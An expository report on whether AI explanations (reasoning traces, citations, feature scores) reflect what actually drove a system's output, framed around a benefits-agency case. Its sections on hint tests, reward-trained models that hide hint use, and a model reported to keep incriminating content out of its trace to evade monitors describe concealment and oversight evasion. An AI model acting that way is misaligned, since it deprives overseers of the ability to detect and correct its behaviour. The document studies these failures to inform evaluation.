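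The figures can be explained without assuming that the models conceal what they know, as the paper's title suggests they do. Hint-related words appeared in 87.8% of traces and 32.8% of final answers. If they had appeared in each independently, 59% of cases would have had them in the trace alone, slightly more than Young found. A trace typically runs to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), while the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, so length may explain much of the gap. The word lists are also loose, since a trace can contain "source", "evaluation" or "consistent" without referring to the hint.

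None of this helps the caseworker much. Whatever the cause, he receives the text that is less likely to mention the influence.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found that models answering medical questions also often fail to disclose what influenced their answers. They tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When they added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but followed it as readily as the others.

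Models predictably follow a flat claim about the correct answer, since they can't distinguish a careless user from someone who knows. A reviewer would still want to know that the claim influenced the recommendation. If a referral letter in a patient's file contains a wrong diagnosis and the system repeats it with a list of supporting symptoms, the doctor may take this for an independent second opinion.

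The other two parts of the study are weaker evidence against the models' explanations than they may seem. In one, the models gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this to suggest that many of the stated steps did not drive the answers. But exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a good doctor might reach the same diagnosis without the silver hair. This is the problem of several sufficient grounds again, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single passages can't show how the passages work together.

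They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. That comparison rests on very few wrong answers. ChatGPT, for example, initially got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

In the last part, the researchers placed the correct option at position B in every worked example, much as Turpin and colleagues had done with (A). No explanation mentioned the position, but it had barely affected the answers, so there was little influence to disclose.

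### Asking the model what influenced it

The caseworker could ask the system about influences its memo may have omitted. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models in December 2025. He added misleading hints to MMLU questions, checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them, and then asked each model whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when asked, the models confirmed noticing it in 99.4%.

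The first figure is not comparable with the 25% and 39% from the Anthropic study because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. A reviewer loses little when the model doesn't mention a hint it ignored. In one such trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer without mentioning the tag and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the tag and disregarded it.

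Mehta goes too far in concluding from the second figure that the models deliberately left the hints out. Models may report a hint because somebody has just asked about one, as he partly recognises in his limitations section. When he instructed models in a separate experiment to check for hints and report them, they reported hints in 150 of 220 trials, even though the questions contained none.

His counts of outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the 99.4%. In the main experiment, models followed the hint without mentioning it in 382 trials, and Mehta classifies 317 of these as denials when asked. But the confirmation rates he reports imply that only about 33 replies denied noticing a hint. The question asked about both noticing and influence, so perhaps many replies admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had any influence. If so, the models were least reliable about whether the hint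 influenced them, which is what a reviewer cares about most.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised disclosure by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The instruction to look for hints raised it to 100% in the main experiment. But in a further experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the same instruction, and models followed the misleading hint in 53.2% of trials, up from 29.5%. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

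A caseworker who asks "Did the psychiatric report affect your advice?" should therefore give little weight to either answer. He will learn more if the agency can run the system again without the report.

### Five rates for one model

DeepSeek-R1 has undergone enough of these tests to show how much the result depends on the test's design. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) adds a fifth figure, for cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion.

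| Study | Disclosure by DeepSeek-R1 | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | 32.3% | All trials with a hint, whether or not R1 followed it |
| Anthropic | 39% | Hint used; average over six kinds |
| Chua and Evans | 59% | R1 switched to the answer the cue suggested |
| *Lie to Me* | 74.8% | R1 switched to the hinted wrong answer; more explicit hints |
| Cornish and Rogers | 30 of 31 | A wrong developer's note changed the answer |

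Young attributes the difference between his figure and Anthropic's to more explicit hints, possible model updates, and a broader definition of acknowledgement used by the judge. The last row comes from puzzles that R1 could solve almost without error, so an incorrect note stood out.

These rates vary too much to take at face value, but they can still give a reviewer a sense of how much to read into silence. Suppose psychiatric reports influence 30% of the agency's recommendations, and a trace never names a report that had no influence. If traces disclose the influence 75% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention the report lowers the chance that it played a part from 30% to about 10%:

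0.30 × 0.25 / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70) = 0.10

If they disclose it only 25% of the time, the chance falls to 24%, and the caseworker learns very little. The caseworker learns more when the report is mentioned, although the mention may understate how much the report mattered.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may understate how informative traces are, because a model can follow most hints without writing anything about them. METR argued in August 2025 that traces can be informative even when such tests class them as unfaithful, and Young thinks his own data support this. METR found traces informative on tasks too hard for the models to do without written reasoning. If a model must write out intermediate steps to complete a calculation, a reader will see them. The high disclosure rate for equations in *Unspoken Hints* fits this explanation.

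In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a corrupted-step test like Lanham and colleagues' on questions that a model had already answered correctly in at least three steps.

| Questions | Usual accuracy of Gemma-2-9B | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

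The three rows are not quite comparable, because the errors in the maths problems were altered numbers or operations, while those in the others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong option. Jia and Mu therefore also tested each kind of error on the other kind of task. Verbal errors in school maths led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in the multi-step arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error.

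The result held for a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It supports METR's general point, but "difficulty" covers two situations. On multi-step arithmetic, the model follows the altered number because it needs its written steps. Among the MMLU subjects, the error rate was highest on global facts (53.7%) and lowest on high-school psychology (7.5%). Questions about global facts depend more on recall than on long working, so a model that accepts a planted falsehood there may not know the answer well. The text changes the answer in both situations, but only the arithmetic steps carry out a computation that a reader can follow. Jia and Mu claim only that the text affects the answer, not that it reports the computation inside the model.

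This distinction also helps reconcile the Anthropic study, in which traces disclosed less on harder questions, with the findings of METR and of Jia and Mu that traces were more important on harder tasks. On a difficult science question, the model is less confident in its own answer and so has more reason to rely on a hint, but using the hint still only requires choosing option C. Disclosure seems to depend on how much written work the model needs to use the particular influence, and the overall difficulty of the question is a poor guide to that.

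The benefits case contains both kinds of influence. To work out the applicant's average income from irregular payslips, with some earnings exempt, a model will probably have to write out the sums, and the caseworker can then check whether it counted a payslip twice. But a psychiatric diagnosis, last year's refusal or a doctor's sceptical remark can influence the recommendation without any written step. Similarly, the trace for a loan application may set out the ratio of debt to income correctly but omit that the applicant's job title made the model less likely to recommend approval.

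So in ordinary support tasks, reasoning traces seem to disclose some influences but omit many of those that a reviewer most needs to find. This is an inference, since none of these hint tests used real benefit or loan files. Traces probably disclose more in long investigations. A system that compares forty bank statements has to keep track of what it has found, and it will probably do some of that in writing.

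How difficult a task is also depends on the model, as the Lanham study suggests, since the larger model relied less on its trace. As support systems move to stronger models, some tasks that now need written reasoning will stop needing it. The recommendations may improve while the traces become less informative about them.

### What training does to the trace

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for fully explaining how it got there. Its reasoning trace may get better at helping it reach correct answers without becoming any clearer to readers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained this way without first showing it good examples, produced traces that were hard to read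 and mixed languages.

Chen, Benton and colleagues found that training of this kind improved disclosure a little at first, but the gains then levelled off. They also studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score. According to *Lie to Me*, these models' traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. An agency that trains a system to agree with its past decisions could create the same problem by accident. If past caseworkers refused more applicants from one district, the model can raise its score by using the address, but disclosing that use doesn't raise the score further.

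Young proposes a similar origin for the gap between traces and final answers. Mentioning a leaked answer key may help the model in the trace but look bad in the answer, so training could remove the mention from the answer and leave it in the trace. This is plausible, but he compared finished models and did not train any to test it. Scoring the trace as well, and penalising suspicious-looking reasoning there, may stop the model from reasoning that way, but the risk is that it only teaches the model not to write such reasoning down.

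Training can also change how much an individual line of the trace affects the answer. Jia and Mu's third model, a small one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, recovered from corrupted steps more often than the other two. This helps accuracy, but it means a reader who finds a mistake in the trace can't assume that it affected the answer. Training can improve disclosure too, as it did in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*.

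OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) argued that reading a model's reasoning trace for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. "Monitorability" is how well a monitor can detect such behaviour. It does not require the trace to reflect the whole computation, because a trace can omit a great deal and still reveal the misbehaviour.

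Nine months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In the model's documentation, OpenAI described the decrease as "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported, and found Astra significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

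OpenAI cautions that its finding that Astra could evade monitors rests largely on tests that pushed the model to do so. In its other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Even so, the company concludes that developers need ways of checking models beyond reading their traces. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting its new model well, so its admission of a decline deserves more weight than a favourable result would.

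The cause of the decline is less clear. TNW (2026) described reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company may have deliberately limited visibility to improve the model's capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to what he called "confused reporting" and promised to write more about it. The decline is real whoever is right, but the remedy may depend on the cause. OpenAI could reverse a particular training choice in a later model, but if the decline comes with greater capability, other developers should expect it too.

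These tests show that disclosure can get worse from one version to the next, even as the model improves in other respects. An agency that ran hint tests on GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have to run them again before relying on Astra's explanations. However, the tests concerned misbehaviour by a very capable model, and they don't measure whether Astra would mention a psychiatric report in a benefits memo.

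## Do citations point to the sources the system used?

A citation seems to be the easiest kind of explanation to check. The caseworker in the benefits case can't inspect the computation behind the score of 0.38, but he can open the employer's letter and look for the income. If he finds it, he knows that the letter supports the memo, but not whether the system took the figure from the letter or would have written the same sentence without it.

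### How a citation gets into the memo

Systems that cite documents usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and gives the language model the question and the passages it finds. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, developers most often divide the source texts into chunks and convert each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can find those close in meaning to the question. Others start with a keyword search. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, divided Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and put the page title at the top of each. For every question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, another model re-ranked them, and the language model received the top five.

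So the model that writes the memo may not receive all of the employer's letter. It may receive the line with the figure 14,000 but not the heading that shows the figure is annual, and the citation would look the same with or without the heading.

Developers can have a model cite sources while it writes, add citations to a finished answer, or answer only from a chosen set of citations it is given. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs* compares all three on patients' questions about their hospital notes. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations supplied by a separate search after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, because that search played no part in producing the answer. They expect citations to be more faithful when the model writes them itself, but see no guarantee of this.

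Citations are not guaranteed to point to the sources a system used, because the system may add them after it has already written an answer. For example, Cohere trained Command R+ to give answers grounded in documents. Its prompt template has the model predict which retrieved documents are relevant, predict which ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with them.

Research agents that divide the work among several models can make further citation mistakes. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, a planner model and several researcher models pass notes to a writer model, and each researcher numbers its sources separately. The marker [3] can therefore refer to a different page in each note, and a writer that copied it without renumbering would cite the wrong page.

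### Does the source exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten commercial models and agents gave as citations. They counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the links were invented, depending on the system. The count could include real pages that failed to open and had never been archived.

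The two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. This difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied most of the two agents' links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

In a second set of questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's health links failed to open, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links, although these figures include real pages that have since gone offline. The health rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.1% and 5.3%. Dead links are easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave these three 2025 models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly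 because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits, and a smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

A benefits agency can check citations more easily because its system cites documents from the agency's own files. Ordinary software can reject any citation that doesn't match a document in those files.

Such checks don't detect a real source on the wrong subject. *BizSage* (2026) reports an audit in which the research agent InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system ran the audit and found no invented references among their own system's 894, so an independent check would be welcome.

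### Does the source support the claim?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, put 800 common medical questions to seven language models. Their software splits each response into single statements and checks each one against the sources provided, as Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* explains. It checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the responses contained something the cited sources did not support, and some sources contradicted the response.

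An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), compared the software's judgements with the consensus of three doctors and found 88% agreement. It also found that models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent links, but nearly half of its responses still made claims that their sources didn't support.

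The 2025 results for GPT-4o with web search were similar. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. If all responses were similar in length, about 60% of the statements in the responses with unsupported statements lacked support, so a doctor who finds one bad citation in an answer has good reason to check the rest. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the doctor has to confirm it some other way.

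Legal vendors have made the boldest claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters claimed that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal queries to the two companies' research tools and found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research 42%. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports something, so the hallucination rates include errors of law as well as bad citations.

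Their examples show how a claim like LexisNexis's can be narrowly true but misleading. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The rules exist, and a link to them would open, but they contain no such paragraph. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from the *Casey* decision. *Casey* is a real case that did use that test, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

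The *Casey* answer would pass a check that its source exists and probably a check that the source supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates these checks from whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose, which includes being up to date. A benefits memo could go wrong in the same way by correctly citing last year's income limit.

The medical and legal figures describe products from 2024 and early 2025, and the current versions may do better. A buyer would need a new audit to find out, because a brochure advertising "linked citations" isn't enough evidence.

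### Did the model use the source?

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that contains the fact. The text would be the same if the model had taken the answer from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call citing a source after answering from memory post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The audits of medical and legal answers did not test for the causal effect.

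Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ adds citations after the fact. They collected its answers to questions from real users, took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again. The pasted phrase is not evidence for the answer, so a model that cites the passage for it is probably just matching words.

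The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the passage came from a random document.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The 57% is how often one model cited one kind of passage when it contained a planted phrase, counting only the answers that repeated the phrase. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's ordinary citations that it added after the fact, which nobody measured. That share could be lower, because ordinary passages contain no planted phrases. It could also be higher, because a model can answer from memory and cite a passage that supports the answer, yet never cite a passage for its planted phrase.

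### A repeat of the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

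| Question set | Origin of the passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the combined figure is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. They can't explain why the rate is much lower for other web pages, and they warn against treating a rate from one collection as a property of the model. An agency would have to run the test on its own files.

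Khan and Bhuyan also ran the passages without the planted words, to see how often the model would have cited them anyway. For relevant but uncited passages, the rate has to be zero, because removing the words restores the original input. The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. When they counted any citation of such a passage anywhere in the answer, the rate without the planted words was 100%, because they had picked those passages for being cited. With the planted words, it was 79% to 90%, which would look terrible without this comparison.

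The control can't explain why Khan and Bhuyan's figure for Natural Questions is so far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found on the same set. Khan and Bhuyan got only 17.8% even when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original source. In Wallat and colleagues' study, Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original. The studies also used different models and counted different answers, and neither study shows how much each difference contributed.

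Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions when it moved its citations, since they had told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain the planted words. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. Either way, a reviewer who opened the cartoon summary would find the answer's wording there and might accept it as the source.

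They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which their developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the Qwen model, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. R-Search did slightly worse, most clearly on RAGTruth, where its rate of unfaithful citations was three points higher. As with reasoning traces, the training did not reward faithfulness, so a correct answer earned the same reward even if the agent cited the wrong source.

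The comparison is limited because the agents had learned to run their own searches, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. That seems worth trying, although a model might learn to resist this one trick without becoming more faithful in general.

### What triggers a citation inside the model

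The planting tests suggest that models cite by matching words. Van Dort and Heuss (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026) looked for the mechanism in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each factual question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop.

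In one example, the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Early in the computation, the model marks "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurs in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision whether to cite, and later layers raise or lower the probability of the citation bracket. Disrupting just one of these components could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could produce a citation by itself.

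Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it, the values at the position of the answer word would be among the strongest influences on the decision to cite, but they were not. Strengthening the components that promote citing restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. These results suggest that citing is at least partly separate from answering, but they don't prove it, because the researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer and so couldn't check how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mainly on questions with a single document.

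If larger models work similarly, matching names would hardly help them tell the right source from the wrong one in a benefits file, because nearly every document in it contains the applicant's name.

### What changes when the source is removed

An agency that can run its own system again has a more direct test. For one claim in the memo and one cited source, it can calculate

removal score = p(claim | all sources) − p(claim | all sources except the cited one)

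where p is the probability that the model assigns to the claim. This is the comprehensiveness formula again, applied to a single statement instead of the whole recommendation.

The memo cites the employer's letter for the applicant's income of 14,000. The model gives this statement a probability of 0.92 with the full file and 0.90 without the letter, so the letter's removal score is only 0.02. This score can understate the letter's contribution, because the applicant had entered the same income on her application form and the model could take it from there. If the agency removes both documents and the probability drops to 0.15, the pair has a score of 0.77, which indicates that the model did get the income from the file and that either document was enough.

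As with the two grounds for refusal, a low score for one source doesn't prove that its citation is unfaithful. The agency could learn more by changing the letter. Wallat and colleagues reason that if somebody alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or rely on something else. If the agency changed the letter's figure to 9,000, the memo might give 9,000, or keep 14,000 and cite the form. Either would be reasonable. If the memo still gave 14,000 and cited the letter, that citation would be unfaithful.

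Even though the letter scores only 0.02, citing it may help the caseworker more than a perfectly faithful citation of the form. He needs to know whether the income is really above the limit, and the letter is stronger evidence because it comes from the employer, while the form contains only the applicant's own figure. He can check the letter and quote it in the refusal.

Someone tracing an error needs a citation to the source the model actually used. If the model cited the letter but relied on the form, and the applicant made a mistake on the form, correcting it could change the recommendation even though the letter stays the same. An auditor who checked only the letter would miss this.

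The memo also cites the psychiatric report, and removal scores for each statement could show whether the report affected the wording of either ground.

### Computing the answer by query

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that logs of an agent's actions often fail to show which source supports which claim, and that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence. But if a language model writes those links, they can be wrong in the same way as any other citation.

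El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, avoid this by having a database compute the answer. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model turns each text into short statements, such as "Borhane Alaouié – nationality – Lebanese", and supplies the words in the text that support each part.
2. Ordinary software finds those words in the source and records their exact position.
3. The language model translates the user's question into a database query.
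4. The database runs the query and returns the answer, together with a formula that records which statements it used and how it combined them.

In the formula, multiplication means that the answer needed both statements, and addition means that either would have been enough. A query for the benefits case might return

income above limit = limit rule × (employer's letter + application form)

The removal score for the letter was almost zero because the form contained the same figure. This formula shows both sources and indicates that one can replace the other. It is also faithful by construction for the query, because the database records the computation it carries out.

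The language model can still make mistakes before the database starts. El Amrani and Galárraga asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* was from. The system correctly answered India, but the word "Indian" in its source described the film, not the director. When they asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* had closed, the system correctly answered 1986, but its query never checked whether the company had published the game. Both answers were right and had complete traces, so only a person who read the source or the query would have noticed the errors.

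The system produced a complete trace for 311 of 400 questions, but under favourable conditions. El Amrani and Galárraga supplied the passages that contained the evidence, so the system didn't have to search for them. They also let the language model see the expected answers while it built the database and wrote the queries, and they don't claim that the results would carry over to new questions. They report that KAG, another system that builds a database from text, could answer from its database only 18% to 34% of the questions in three test sets, and searched the text for the rest.

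Missing answers are a particular risk for the benefits agency. In one case, the system had extracted the name and date of birth of a man's father but had stored the father under two identifiers. As a result, the query returned nothing and there was no formula to inspect. The memo's residence ground depends on this kind of empty result. If the file contains a tenancy agreement in the applicant's maiden name, a query for proof of residence under her current name may find nothing, and the caseworker will have no source to open that would reveal the mistake.

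## Do feature scores and reason codes show what a scoring model relied on?

Lenders, hospitals and benefit agencies often hold the facts they need in a table, with a row for each person and columns for income, blood pressure or years at the current address. Scoring models suit such data and are cheap to run, and an agency can compare their scores with what happened to past applicants. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that ensembles of decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts, have mostly outperformed neural networks in credit-scoring benchmarks.

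A scoring model produces only a number, so developers add an explanation. The reviewer may see the inputs ranked by their effect on the score, or a scan with some regions highlighted. Other systems show reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "insufficient length of residence", or the smallest change that would have altered the result. Software calculates all of these from the model, so they are more firmly connected to the actual basis than a rationale is. But there are several defensible ways to measure how much an input mattered, and the reviewer seldom learns which one the software used.

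### Dividing up a score

Suppose the benefits agency's scoring model uses only two inputs: whether proof of residence is missing and whether the applicant has recently changed address. Income then has no effect on the score, whatever is written about it in the memo. A typical applicant with complete papers and a settled address has a baseline score of 0.60. The score falls to 0.45 if only the proof of residence is missing, to 0.55 if only the address has recently changed, and to 0.38 if both are true.

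The missing document lowers the score by 0.15 if counted first and by 0.17 if counted second. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages its effect over the possible orders.

| Order | Missing document | Change of address |
|---|---|---|
| Document first | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 | 0.38 − 0.45 = −0.07 |
| Address first | 0.38 − 0.55 = −0.17 | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.16 | −0.06 |

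The two averages add up to −0.22, exactly the fall from 0.60 to 0.38. For any number of inputs M, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values.

A model with twenty inputs has over a million sets of inputs to score, so the widely used tool SHAP usually estimates the Shapley values. Its KernelSHAP version scores a sample of the sets and replaces each "absent" input with values from a background dataset, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

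SHAP owes much of its reputation to a theorem, set out in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025). Among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to give it the same or more effect. LIME, which uses randomly altered copies of a case and gives more weight to those that resemble the original, has no such guarantee. Its numbers don't add up to the difference from a baseline, which makes it hard to check whether anything is missing, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out. Its results can also change from one run to the next because the alterations are random.

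### The choice of baseline

The theorem doesn't determine the baseline. Suppose the agency compares the applicant with somebody who also lacks proof of residence but has a settled address. The baseline score is then 0.45, the missing document contributes nothing, and the change of address contributes −0.07. The model, the applicant and her score of 0.38 haven't changed, but the caseworker's screen now shows the change of address as the only factor. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the second why she scored lower than others with incomplete papers.

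Correlated inputs cause a different problem. People who have just moved often lack proof of residence at the new address. If nearly all the movers in the agency's past files lacked it, the data can hardly show which fact matters. One trained model might subtract 0.22 for the missing document and nothing for the move, while another does the reverse. The two models would give almost every past applicant the same score, and SHAP would describe each correctly. But an applicant who then supplied a tenancy agreement would rise to 0.60 under the first model and stay at 0.38 under the second.

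Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and include every input all at once. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, income and debt-to-income ratio can each rank first in about half of 20 retrained models. Their rankings average over many cases, so the figures do not measure how often the reasons for a single refusal would change. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting ties. That gives a steadier account of the data, but an applicant refused by one model needs to know what that model did.

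### Reason codes and the smallest change

A lender can turn such numbers into reason codes by taking the inputs that lowered the score most and printing a standard phrase for each. For the benefits applicant, the codes would be "proof of residence missing" and "recent change of address".

Both codes name something that lowered her score: the missing document and the lack of a settled address. She needs 0.50 to pass. Supplying the document would raise her score to 0.55, but a settled address without the document would raise it only to 0.45. Supplying the document is therefore the smallest change that reverses the result, and the agency can confirm this by running the model again.

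Earlier research that Arunkumar reviews also found that reason codes often name inputs that cannot alter the decision. The codes are based on the assumption that a person can change one input at a time. But in user studies of denials with a single reason, they helped people reverse the decision as often as counterfactual explanations did.

### What a contribution does not say about a change

When income makes a negative contribution to an applicant's score, a slightly lower income could either raise or lower that score. Suppose a model's only input is income. The baseline applicant earns 10,000 and scores 0.60, and another applicant earns 14,000 and scores 0.45, so income contributes −0.15 to the second applicant's score. If the score falls in a straight line between the two incomes, it is about 0.49 at 13,000, and earning 1,000 less would raise the second applicant's score. If the score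 instead dips to 0.40 at 13,000 and recovers to 0.45 at 14,000, earning 1,000 less would lower it. The contribution is −0.15 in both cases because it depends only on the scores at 10,000 and 14,000.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference from the baseline and that treat inputs separately when the model does. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. If the model can take flexible enough shapes, then for any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. So for any rule for reading the contributions,

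specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the guaranteed rate at which the rule correctly identifies models in which, for example, a lower income would help, and specificity is the guaranteed rate for models in which it would not. If a rule has 70% sensitivity, its specificity can be at most 30%, which is no better than flipping a weighted coin without looking at the model.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods by moving one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. LIME and plain gradients (the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in an input) could do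 better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The experiments did not cover the tree ensembles common in credit scoring. The contributions can still be accurate as a comparison with the baseline, but the theorem means that a caseworker should not turn them into advice without a further check. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and recording the new output. The agency would then find that the tenancy agreement raises the score to 0.55.

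*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that even exactly computed SHAP scores can mislead people about which inputs matter, so more computing time would not fix the problem.

### When two methods disagree

A developer who is unsure of one explanation method may run another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one explanation and against it under the other.

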